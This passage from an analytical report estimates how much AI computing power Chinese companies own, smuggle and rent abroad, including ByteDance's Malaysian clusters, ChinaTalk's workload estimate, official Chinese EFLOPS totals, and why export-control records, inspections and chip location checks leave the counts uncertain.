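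That is the amount available for anyone to rent. Chinese companies could use all of it only if nearly every other customer used none, so it is weak evidence of how much they actually rent. King's lower bound comes from press reports of specific deals, and King considers it close to the truth if those reports are accurate. The true amount could still be lower than this bound, and ChinaTalk's range extends below it.

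Estimates that divide a rental budget by an hourly price are much less stable. In early 2025 the press reported that ByteDance planned to spend $7 billion that year on renting Nvidia chips, which ByteDance denied. Tom's Hardware calculated in *ByteDance plans to sidestep U.S. sanctions by renting Nvidia GPUs* that this would pay for about 615,000 H100s running all year at $1.30 an hour, but doubted that so many were available. The same money would rent about 400,000 at $2 an hour and about 266,000 at $3.

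Researchers disagree about whether the rented chips can be used for large training runs. ChinaTalk argues that the delay in sending data between China and distant data centres probably rules this out. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, writes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Carnegie's account is more plausible, because the fast exchanges during training happen between chips in the same cluster, while engineers in China mainly send instructions and data.

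### ByteDance and Oracle in Johor

In June 2025 SemiAnalysis described ByteDance as Oracle's largest GPU customer. It expected the electrical capacity of the largest cluster the two companies shared to reach 600 to 700 megawatts within a year, and perhaps 2 gigawatts by 2028.

A more recent estimate, Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026), puts data-centre developer DayOne's campus in Johor at 584,000 H100e and 473 megawatts as of October. It is based on satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements. The chips appear to be H100s and B300s. If the campus's H100e per megawatt is typical of the cluster that SemiAnalysis described, 600 to 700 megawatts would support about 740,000 to 865,000 H100e.

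The link to ByteDance is an inference, because Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown. SemiAnalysis reports that ByteDance is by far DayOne's largest customer and Oracle the second largest. ByteDance therefore probably uses much of the campus, but there is no published figure for its share.

Oracle owns another site on the Indonesian island of Batam, near Singapore. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) estimates the site at 84,000 H100e. According to SemiAnalysis, people in the industry widely believe that ByteDance uses most of Oracle's GPU capacity in Southeast Asia. That would probably include Batam, although nobody has confirmed it.

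ByteDance also rents from smaller companies. Aolani Cloud has leased it H100 servers in Malaysia since February 2025 and planned to add about 36,000 B200s, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, citing a Wall Street Journal report from March 2026. At 2.5 H100e per chip, the B200s would equal 90,000 H100e. Adding them to the DayOne figure could count some chips twice if Aolani rents space on the DayOne campus.

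### The US rule of November 2026

The new rule requires suppliers to obtain a licence before sending restricted chips to any data centre they know will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, but it does not ban renting outright. The threshold is 12 million units on the export rules' existing measure of computing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or roughly 300 B200s. The DayOne campus has about 770 times the threshold amount.

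The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so splitting a large cluster across several buildings would not avoid it. Morrison Foerster explains that operators already serving Chinese customers have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The limit alone is therefore no reason to lower estimates of rented chips for December 2026, although some customers have already dropped planned deals.

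An exemption makes the rule's later effect hard to predict. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. ByteDance could be one of the main beneficiaries, since TikTok depends on such a system. It might keep access to the chips that recommend videos and lose access to those that train its language models, but it has not published how many it uses for each purpose.

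The rule also requires a licence for chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that file reports. So Oracle could still bring chips into Johor for other customers without that licence, but it would need a licence to serve ByteDance with them above the threshold.

Planned data centres may be affected more than existing clusters. *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) quotes a former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project as saying that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen". This is one person's opinion about capacity that does not exist yet, so it is no reason to halve ChinaTalk's estimate of one million H100e.

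If the US government refused every licence and no exemption applied, Chinese companies could lose access to nearly all of that million. The chips' owners could rent them to others. Some Chinese customers might buy smuggled chips instead, as Epoch AI thinks they did after earlier controls. That would move computing power from the rental estimate to the smuggling estimate.

### How ChinaTalk reaches 2.8 million

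ChinaTalk's total for all the computing power that Chinese companies own or rent has four parts:

| Source | H100e | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
| Chips used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |
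| Total | About 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

Smuggled and rented chips make up 52% of the estimated total and account for 77% of the width of its range. Official imports are the best documented part and account for only 6% of the width, so better sales data would hardly narrow the range.

The low and high ends of the overall range match the sums of the four estimates' low and high ends, so the range is wider than a true 90% interval unless all four estimates err in the same direction. Some errors could well go in opposite directions. For example, an analyst might count Megaspeed's missing chips as smuggled when Chinese companies were renting them.

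About 1.9 million of the 2.8 million H100e come from Nvidia, assuming nearly all the rented chips are Nvidia's. The rest comes from Chinese-made chips and a small number of AMD chips. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate with Epoch AI's would raise the overall total to about 3.05 million. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much work Chinese AI systems do, also came to about 2.8 million.

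### What belongs to which company

Almost none of the smuggled chips are known to belong to the companies covered here. Indictments and investigations mostly name the sellers. One of the few buyers in Epoch AI's cases is a Chinese electrical appliance maker, for which a broker arranged a $120 million order. Epoch AI does not know how much the buyers of smuggled chips overlap with Nvidia's official customers.

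The exceptions are small or disputed. DeepSeek very probably used Blackwell chips for its V4 models, but it may have rented them abroad. Moonshot denies the reported contract for 256 B300 chips.

No evidence supports dividing the smuggled chips among companies in proportion to their official purchases. That method would assign ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which accounted for about 80% of H20 demand, some 530,000 of the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled. But large companies with business abroad risk more by buying smuggled chips than small Chinese firms do, and they can rent good chips lawfully.

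Rented clusters are easier to connect to a customer, although the evidence is still thin:

| Customer | Cluster | H100e | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | DayOne campus, Johor | Up to 584,000 | Inferred from DayOne's customers; share unknown |
| ByteDance | Oracle, Batam | Up to 84,000 | Inferred from reports about Oracle |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | About 90,000 | Press report of a plan |
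| Tencent | 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud company | About 37,500 | Reported contract worth $1.2 billion |
| Alibaba | Speedmatrix, Johor | Unknown | Press report |

The Carnegie Endowment is the source for the Tencent contract. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba. The United States put Speedmatrix and Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in November 2026, so Alibaba may no longer have access to these chips.

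ByteDance shows how much the treatment of rented chips matters. Suppose that it owns only the 230,000 chips that Omdia estimated for 2024, all of them H20s, and the 10,000 H200s delivered in 2026. This leaves out its other purchases, but it is enough for the comparison:

| What the count includes | H100e | Compared with owned chips |
|---|---|---|
| Owned chips only | 44,400 | 1 |
| Owned chips and half of the DayOne campus | 336,400 | 7.6 times |
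| Owned chips and the whole DayOne campus | 628,400 | 14 times |

If the campus held only B300s, at about 2.5 H100e each, it would have about 234,000 chips. Including them all would roughly double ByteDance's count, from 240,000 chips to 474,000, but multiply its computing power by 14.

The estimates for ByteDance and Tencent also differ only when rented chips are counted. Without them, on the same assumptions, each company has 44,400 H100e. With the Japanese contract, Tencent would have about 82,000. ByteDance would have four times as much if it used half of the DayOne campus.

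## Estimates from data-centre capacity and workloads

Analysts can estimate China's computing power without counting chips, either from the capacity of the data centres that house and power them or from the amount of AI work the chips do, which outsiders can partly measure. Neither method separates Nvidia's chips from those of other makers.

### How much data-centre power China has

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) introduced a SemiAnalysis survey of more than 1,000 Chinese data centres run by over 60 operators. The survey puts their combined capacity at more than 24 gigawatts. By the same firm's count, the United States has 56 gigawatts, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa together have about 14.

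SemiAnalysis built its Chinese total from data on individual buildings. For its global survey, the firm uses property records, permits, power usage and satellite images, according to its *Datacenter Industry Model*. It sells the detailed data, so only its clients can check the total building by building.

Other published estimates of China's capacity differ 15-fold, probably in part because some include unfinished projects. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 24 gigawatts excludes about 20 gigawatts of projects with expected dates and another 30 gigawatts that companies have only announced. Including both would triple the total.

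ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the delivered capacity and rents nearly all of it, mostly from colocation companies. These companies rent out space and power, and their tenants normally install their own servers, so the chips would usually count as part of ByteDance's fleet.

### From gigawatts to chips

An H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts. Its share of the server, network and cooling brings this to roughly 1.5 kilowatts. A fifth of 24 gigawatts is 4.8 gigawatts, which gives:

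4,800,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.5 = 3.2 million H100s

Nvidia has officially sold only about 1.9 million AI chips to all Chinese buyers, so most of ByteDance's power must supply other machines or go unused. Even at 1.5 kilowatts each, those chips would need 2.9 gigawatts, or 12% of national capacity. The smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate would add less than 1 gigawatt.

ByteDance needs many ordinary servers to store and deliver videos, and it also uses Chinese AI chips. Some of the data-centre space may be empty. Everlyn and colleagues describe vacancy rates in China as high, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) said 71.4% of server racks nationwide were in use, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026).

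SemiAnalysis plans to add AI capacity to its model in a later update. Without that figure, an analyst has to guess what share of ByteDance's power goes to AI chips. A 10% share would be enough power for 320,000 H100s, and a 50% share would be enough for 1.6 million.

The type of chip matters even more. The table shows how much computing power 4.8 gigawatts could support with different equipment, assuming 1.2 kilowatts per installed H20 because the chip itself draws about 0.3 kilowatts less than an H100.

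| Equipment | Kilowatts per H100e | H100e on 4.8 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| H100s and B300s, as at the DayOne campus in Johor | 0.8 | 5.9 million |
| H100s only | 1.5 | 3.2 million |
| Huawei chips, as at a campus in Inner Mongolia | 1.8 | 2.7 million |
| H20s only | 8 | 0.6 million |

ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* reports that Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix system draws nearly 600 kilowatts, about four times as much as Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system. A data centre with a fixed power supply can therefore run far fewer of the Huawei systems.

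Estimating Nvidia chips from power capacity can give a wrong count, as the Inner Mongolia campus in Ulanqab shows. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that the campus has 221 megawatts of power for computing equipment and 123,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI lists ByteDance as the owner and user of the chips, but calls both entries speculative. Dividing 221 megawatts by 1.5 kilowatts per H100 would give ByteDance about 147,000 H100s there. But Epoch AI thinks the chips are Huawei Ascend 910Cs, so the number of Nvidia chips may be zero.

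Epoch AI estimates a building's computing power from cooling equipment, chip availability and chip efficiency, without having observed those chips directly. It treats a building as operational three months after satellite images show that the structure is complete, so the estimate would be temporarily too high if ByteDance or another tenant took longer to install its servers.

Power capacity is most useful for checking claims about a single site. For example, 50,000 H100s need about 75 megawatts, so a 20-megawatt data centre cannot run them all. Power capacity rarely rules out an estimate for a whole company. If the 230,000 chips that Omdia attributed to ByteDance in 2024 were all H20s, they would need about 280 megawatts, which is 6% of the capacity that ByteDance occupies. Its data centres could therefore hold several times as many chips.

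The supply of leased power abroad also gives no reason to doubt ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese companies use about one million H100e remotely. Everlyn and colleagues expect the capacity that Chinese hyperscalers lease overseas to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. That implies about 2 gigawatts in 2026, enough for 1.3 million H100s if all of it were ready and used for AI. This figure excludes the hundreds of thousands of GPUs that these companies rent from Western clouds.

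### ChinaTalk's estimate from workloads

The second method starts from the work that AI systems do. In April 2026, the day after publishing its count of chips, ChinaTalk estimated how much computing power Chinese chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, video generators and surveillance systems need, and added the needs of training. The calculation has five steps:

- Serving users keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock.
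- Only 55% of the chips installed for this work are busy at any moment, because demand falls at night and operators keep spare capacity. The installed chips therefore come to 237,000 ÷ 55%, or 431,000 H100e.
- Training needs another 128,000 H100e.
- Together these make about 558,000 H100e, which ChinaTalk calls the minimum that China could have.
- Only 20% of all the chips China has ever bought are doing anything at a given moment, so the total is 558,000 ÷ 20%, or 2.8 million H100e.

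ChinaTalk's training figure of about 128,000 H100e comes from an estimated budget of 298 million H100e-hours a year. ChinaTalk started with the 2.788 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 and multiplied them by 1.5, because it believes Chinese labs understate their computing. It then estimated how much training five major labs, ten mid-sized ones and five state or military organisations do in a year. The total equals about 71 V3-sized runs at the adjusted size. To convert the budget into chips, ChinaTalk divided it by 2,336 useful hours per chip, which assumes that training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation.

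The last step has by far the largest effect. ChinaTalk considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible for the share of chips that are active:

| Share of all chips active | Total as ChinaTalk calculates it | Total from active computing only |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million H100e | 2.7 million H100e |
| 20% | 2.8 million H100e | 1.4 million H100e |
| 30% | 1.9 million H100e | 0.9 million H100e |

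The right-hand column corrects an apparent mistake in ChinaTalk's calculation. If 20% of all chips are active at a given moment, the total is the number of active chips divided by 20%. ChinaTalk instead divides 558,000 H100e, which already includes idle chips. Of the 431,000 H100e installed for serving users, 194,000 are idle on average. Training uses 298 million H100e-hours a year (8,760 hours), so on average only about 34,000 of the 128,000 training H100e are working.

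Active computing is therefore 237,000 + 34,000, or 271,000 H100e. If 20% of Chinese chips are active, the total is about 1.4 million H100e, half of ChinaTalk's published total of 2.8 million. ChinaTalk's total would mean that only 9.7% are active, just below the range it considers plausible.

ChinaTalk's division would be correct if the 20% meant the share of chips that companies have put into service. Then 2.2 million H100e, four fifths of the total, would be in transit, in storage or waiting for a data centre. That is hard to believe when Z.ai has raised prices because it lacks computing power. It also conflicts with ChinaTalk's explanation of the 20%, which counts training chips standing idle between runs as inactive, even though the 128,000 figure already allows for them.

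### How reliable the inputs are

Some AI chips in China stand idle. ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* described a surplus in 2024, after many companies had stopped training their own new models, but reported that it should end around mid-2025. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, wrote that use varied widely between AI data centres and that those built by local governments needed to become more useful. It also reported that one centre in Ningbo was more than 80% used. Average use may be 20% nationally, but it could be much higher at ByteDance or Alibaba.

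The size of the workload is also uncertain. ChinaTalk's largest category for serving users is business customers, at 50,000 H100e. It started from OpenAI's disclosure that about 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, this usage would require about 41,000 H100e. ChinaTalk then added other American companies, largely by judgement, and put Chinese demand at 40% of the American total. The 50,000 therefore implies an American total of 125,000 H100e, two thirds of which has no direct evidence. ChinaTalk gives a range of 20,000 to 70,000 for the Chinese figure.

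The paper's least certain estimate is the 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial uses. Another 30,000 H100e are for recommendation systems such as Douyin's, although much of that work runs on less powerful chips.

ChinaTalk seems to assume different speeds for different kinds of work. It estimates that 300 million casual users, at about 1,000 tokens a day each, need about 1,000 H100e. That implies 12.5 million tokens per H100e-hour, nearly 16 times the rate for business customers. Smaller models could explain some of the difference.

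This matters because there is now an official count of tokens. Chinese AI systems handled more than 140 trillion a day in March 2026, according to National Data Administration figures in CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026). A reader pointed out under ChinaTalk's article that this seemed to require 7.3 million H100e, and the arithmetic is right for the slower rate:

140 trillion tokens ÷ 24 hours ÷ 0.8 million = 7.3 million H100e

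That is 31 times ChinaTalk's estimate for all serving, and more than twice its estimate of all the chips China has. Processing the same tokens at the faster rate would take about 470,000 H100e, still twice ChinaTalk's 237,000. The 237,000 H100e could handle all the tokens only if each processed about 25 million an hour.

Such speeds may be possible if the official count includes the tokens in users' prompts, because a chip processes a prompt much faster than it generates an answer. But the count is not evidence that 237,000 is precise. If 470,000 is used instead, the corrected total at 20% rises from 1.4 million to about 2.5 million H100e.

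ChinaTalk also uses the H100e unit inconsistently. It measures serving by the number of tokens an H100 can produce but counts chips by arithmetic speed, which undervalues the H20 for serving. If H20s did all the serving, each as fast as an H100, the 431,000 H100e installed for serving would be 431,000 H20s, which equal only 65,000 H100e in ChinaTalk's chip count.

### Why the two matching totals prove little

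ChinaTalk's count of chips, including smuggled and rented ones, came to almost the same total as the workload estimate. The workload article gives the count as about 2.7 million H100e, although the count's four parts add up to slightly over 2.8 million. Different authors made the two estimates and shared their results only after both were finished, so nobody adjusted one to fit the other.

Still, the two estimates were likely to agree because both have wide ranges. The workload estimate ranges from 1.9 to 5.6 million, depending on one assumption about idle chips, and the chip count ranges from 1.8 to 4.8 million. ChinaTalk acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

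The workload figures may be more useful for estimating what share of China's chips is in use at any moment. If the country has 2.8 million H100e and 271,000 are active, the share is about 10%. If serving users takes 470,000, it is about 17%.

ChinaTalk also projected that China would need about 5 million H100e by the end of 2026 if use doubled, 11 million if it grew fivefold and 22 million if it grew tenfold. It assumed that the same share of chips would stay idle. But a company with four idle chips for every busy one could serve twice as many users without buying more chips, so the projections are not evidence that any company's fleet has grown.

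### The Chinese government's totals

The Chinese government publishes a national total for "intelligent computing power", meaning capacity suited to AI. It reached 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, 146% more than a year earlier, according to *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026). One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second.

To convert this into H100s, one must know the precision, or how many bits each number in the calculations has. An H100 works much faster on short numbers than on long ones. The announcement did not state the precision, and the result depends heavily on it:

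| Precision assumed | Speed of one H100 (trillion operations per second) | H100e in 2,592 EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 1.3 million |
| 16-bit | 990 | 2.6 million |
| 32-bit | 67 | 39 million |

Officials seem to have changed the numerical precision at which they count computing power, without always saying so. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) set a target of more than 300 EFLOPS of total computing power by 2025, with 35% of it, or about 105 EFLOPS, for AI. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reported that MIIT put AI computing power at 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024.

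By June 2025 the total was 788 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision, according to CAICT. If the earlier figure was also at 16-bit precision, China would have added the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s in six months. But the H20s that Nvidia officially delivered to China from February to April 2025 were equivalent to only about 60,000 H100s, so the earlier figure was probably at 32-bit precision.

CAICT's report seems to mix figures measured at different precisions. It gives the country's eight main computing hubs 215.5 EFLOPS in early 2025, of which 80.8%, or 174 EFLOPS, was for AI. That would be less than a quarter of the national total, yet CGTN (2026) reported that the hubs had more than 80% of China's AI computing power by March 2026. A difference in precision would explain this better than a sudden move of most of the country's chips to the hubs.

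Comparisons with supercomputers also mix different measures of computing power. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compared the 1,882 EFLOPS that China reported in spring 2026 with its machines on the Top500 list, which ranks supercomputers by their speed on more demanding calculations. The article says the total would fall to between 120 and 230 EFLOPS by that standard. China has also stopped submitting its best machines to the list.

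The most recent totals are easier to use because their precision is stated or can be inferred. CGTN gave the March 2026 total at 16-bit precision, and Xinhua (2026) did the same for the June total of 2,185 EFLOPS. At 990 trillion operations per second for each H100, these totals equal 1.9 million and 2.2 million H100e. The September total probably uses the same precision, because its growth rate implies about 1,050 EFLOPS a year earlier, which falls between the totals for June and December 2025.

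The March figure is close to ChinaTalk's count for the mainland, which is about 1.8 million H100e without remotely used chips. The March figure is a better check on that count than the workload estimate because it needs no assumption about idle chips. But it is unclear from the announcements which chips qualify, or whether officials use the doubled speeds that makers advertise for sparse calculations. If they do, the March total falls to 950,000 H100e.

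Officials may not measure all of this capacity directly, either. CGTN reported that the national monitoring platform was connected to 1,370 of the 1,880 EFLOPS, which leaves out more than a quarter. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gave the official total for the end of 2025 as 1,590 EFLOPS, while IDC (2025) had forecast 1,037 EFLOPS for that year. Installations may have outpaced the forecast, or the government may have counted more kinds of equipment.

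MIIT said in July 2026 that China had 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 accelerators each. That makes more than 520,000 accelerators in total, but MIIT did not identify their makers or owners.

None of these totals shows how many of the chips are Nvidia's. Nvidia's official sales since 2022, about 400,000 H100e, would be roughly 18% of the June total if all those chips were still running. From March to September 2026 the national total grew by 38%, or about 720,000 H100e at 16-bit precision. Nvidia officially delivered only small numbers of H200s in that time, so Chinese chips probably account for most of the growth. Assuming that Tencent's Nvidia fleet grew at the national rate would add 38% to it in those six months, but the only deliveries reported for Tencent on the mainland were about 10,000 H200s.

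## Why the counts cannot be verified

An outsider can't trace a particular Nvidia chip to ByteDance or Tencent, and Nvidia often can't either, because the records are split among different organisations that keep most of them confidential. These records cover most points in a chip's life, from Nvidia's invoice to the asset list of the company that runs it.

### One chip's path from Nvidia to a user

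When Nvidia sells a B200 to a server maker, it knows the model, the price and the immediate buyer, but investors see only Nvidia's revenue. The US government can request more detailed records. In May 2025, Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026).

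The server maker then records its own customer, which may be a front company. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that a firm they call Company-1 bought far more servers than it could store or use, and that brokers moved most of them to China. Supermicro's sales ledger could have recorded Company-1's purchases accurately without identifying the final users.

A cloud company that buys the chips knows which ones it has and who rents them. One such company, Megaspeed, bought from Nvidia directly and from the server maker Aivres, according to Epoch AI. Nobody has publicly accounted for about 50,000 (37%) of the GPUs Megaspeed imported.

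A user that owns its chips can resell them. Caijing reported that ByteDance had done so, ByteDance called the report untrue, and no public record can show which is right. Selling export-controlled chips within China is not illegal, so resales there are less likely to appear in court documents, which are one of the main sources on smuggling elsewhere.

When a company uses chips that a subsidiary bought or that it leases, the invoice carries another company's name. In May, the Commerce Department's export control bureau confirmed that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary still needs a US licence for restricted chips (BIS, 2026). The licence application should reveal the parent, but applications are confidential. The best record of leased chips is the rental contract, and MiniMax's listing document identified its cloud suppliers only by letters.

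Chips can also sit in storage. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s in August 2026, built largely for Chinese customers. Together they had more computing power than all the chips Nvidia had officially sold to China since 2022. Counting chips produced instead of chips delivered would more than double that total, even though the stored chips were not in China.

Only the owner reliably knows when a chip fails or is retired. Nvidia may learn of a failure if a lawful customer asks for a repair, but ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips. Company accounts are little help because a write-down like Baidu's in 2025 combines losses on many kinds of assets.

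### What each party knows and what it gains

Nvidia has the best information on shipments, but it benefits when people believe that export controls cost it many sales and that few of its chips reach China illegally. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and notes that he pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes. The Commerce Department asked for the Megaspeed records that month, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June.

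On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that the supply chain had "sources of leakages", a change from his earlier public position. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he still maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. This claim is about what Nvidia believed, and it doesn't include a number of diverted chips.

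Huang has also told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to zero, which supports his argument against the controls. The figure covers only new official sales, not the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought earlier and still run.

The Chinese companies know how many chips they hold, but they have reasons to overstate or understate the number. A company raising money wants to seem well supplied, and Z.ai assured investors that its place on a US trade blacklist had done it no material harm. A lab looks efficient if it reports using few chips, and it risks sanctions if it admits to using banned ones. DeepSeek has published the size of the cluster that trained V3 but not how many chips it holds in total.

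The US Commerce Department holds the licence files and can demand exporters' records. It benefits from a low figure when defending its decision to license H200s and a high one when describing its success against smugglers. The joint statement cites six investigations in which 17 defendants were charged over "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors. The government also has a financial interest, because the Treasury takes 25% of every licensed H200 sale.

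China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, must approve each H200 purchase, so it should know how many H200s each company has lawfully ordered for the mainland, but it does not publish the numbers. Announcing a large national total of computing power is good publicity for the government, but revealing that much of it came from Nvidia would undercut its policy of relying on domestic chips. The industry ministry, for example, publishes a count of large computing centres without naming the makers of their chips.

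Analysts profit from selling detailed estimates, but they know much less than the Chinese companies do. American AI developers and their suppliers know even less, and they can use a high figure for a Chinese rival to argue for tighter export controls. But some errors may be misunderstandings, as Alexandr Wang's claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s probably was.

GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, which sell tracking technology, urged Congress to require location checks and acknowledged that they would benefit, according to Sputnik's Chinese service (2026), which relayed an NBC report.

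### Inspections

In an end-use check, officials visit a buyer to see whether it has the goods and uses them as promised. American agents and Singaporean police carried one out at Megaspeed in June 2025 and interviewed its chief executive. The visit came at least five months after the US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. Neither department has published how many chips the agents found.

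Counting chips at this scale takes a lot of staff. The 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites would fill 10,750 eight-chip servers. One inspector who spent five minutes on each server would need about 22 working weeks. Inspectors can check a sample instead, but a sample may miss a shortfall confined to one building.

An inspection also covers only the day of the visit, and the smugglers who reportedly supplied DeepSeek moved the chips afterwards.

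Nvidia's own visits have similar limits. The $120 million order for a Chinese appliance maker was large enough to require an Nvidia inspection to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI nevertheless includes the order's 2,400 chips in its list of alleged smuggling.

Reports differ on why the Commerce Department's Megaspeed inquiry stopped. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the investigators' work came to a sudden halt. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to the Justice Department, and the joint statement says that Justice took the lead in a criminal investigation. Nobody had reported charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed by 11 November. The government's best evidence on the missing chips is now in a criminal file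 that outsiders cannot read.

### H200 licences, official testimony and customs statistics

The H200 licences create better records than earlier sales did. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) require laboratory tests before export, and the company receiving the chips must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The applicant must also list remote users that are in China or have a parent company there, and those from seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

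BIS could use these files to see which company is due to receive a chip and who is expected to rent time on it. But the applicant lists those customers before the chips start running, and the customers can change later. The conditions also apply only to chips sold under these licences, so they did not cover the roughly 1.5 million H20s that Nvidia sold to China.

Jeffrey Kessler, the commerce under secretary who oversees BIS, gave the main official account of H200 exports on 14 July 2026. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "very few shipments against licenses for H200s and equivalents" and called the quantity "trivial", Quaggin reported. His bureau issues the licences, so he was in a good position to know.

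His statement covered only licensed shipments, not smuggled chips or those that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also went out of date quickly, because the first sizable deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, roughly 20,000 chips, followed in August. That is about 2% of the 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that American officials had approved, so "trivial" might still have been a fair description of the total.

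Customs statistics are public, and Epoch AI used them for its October 2026 estimate of where computing power ends up. The statistics group goods by broad tariff category, value and trading partner. An AI server can share a category with ordinary servers, and the published tables do not name the importer or the chip model. Smugglers may misdescribe goods or not declare them. Chips that ByteDance rents in Johor are recorded as Malaysian imports, if they appear separately at all.

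### Location checks

Nvidia already has a chip-locating tool called Fleet Intelligence. It uses server data and communication delays to assess whether a chip is at its authorised site, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

The delay in a chip's reply limits how far away the chip can be, because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a computer in Singapore gets the reply within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore and where a reply would take at least 38 milliseconds. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because a busy network adds delay. The reply must also prove the chip's identity, or a nearby computer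 could answer in its place.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require cloud companies based outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool would let them verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits. At the time it covered just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs, less than 2% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Huang said Nvidia had shipped outside China through October 2025.

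The requirement will not cover every data centre that Chinese companies use. It does not apply to Oracle, an American company that rents chips to ByteDance in Southeast Asia. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, expects it to affect companies that resell Nvidia servers in Malaysia and Singapore.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would go further by requiring advanced chips to be tracked through facility inspections, company statements, or signals that a GPU sends when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Company statements would add little to what customers already tell Nvidia, but signals could show that a chip had moved after an inspection.

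The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Opponents also fear that the requirements would hurt exports. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, replied that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) notes that the company had earlier declined to say whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling.

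Fleet Intelligence weakens the objection that location checks are infeasible, at least for customers that cooperate. Smugglers will not run the tool willingly, but Nvidia could notice that their chips were missing. If a cloud company had bought 136,000 GPUs and the tool detected only 86,000, Nvidia would know within days that it had to look for the other 50,000.

Beijing objects to location checks on security grounds. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20 and cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. A location check based on signal delay does not need to read a customer's data, but Chinese officials would have to trust American software or hardware not to do so. They could respond by steering companies further towards domestic chips.

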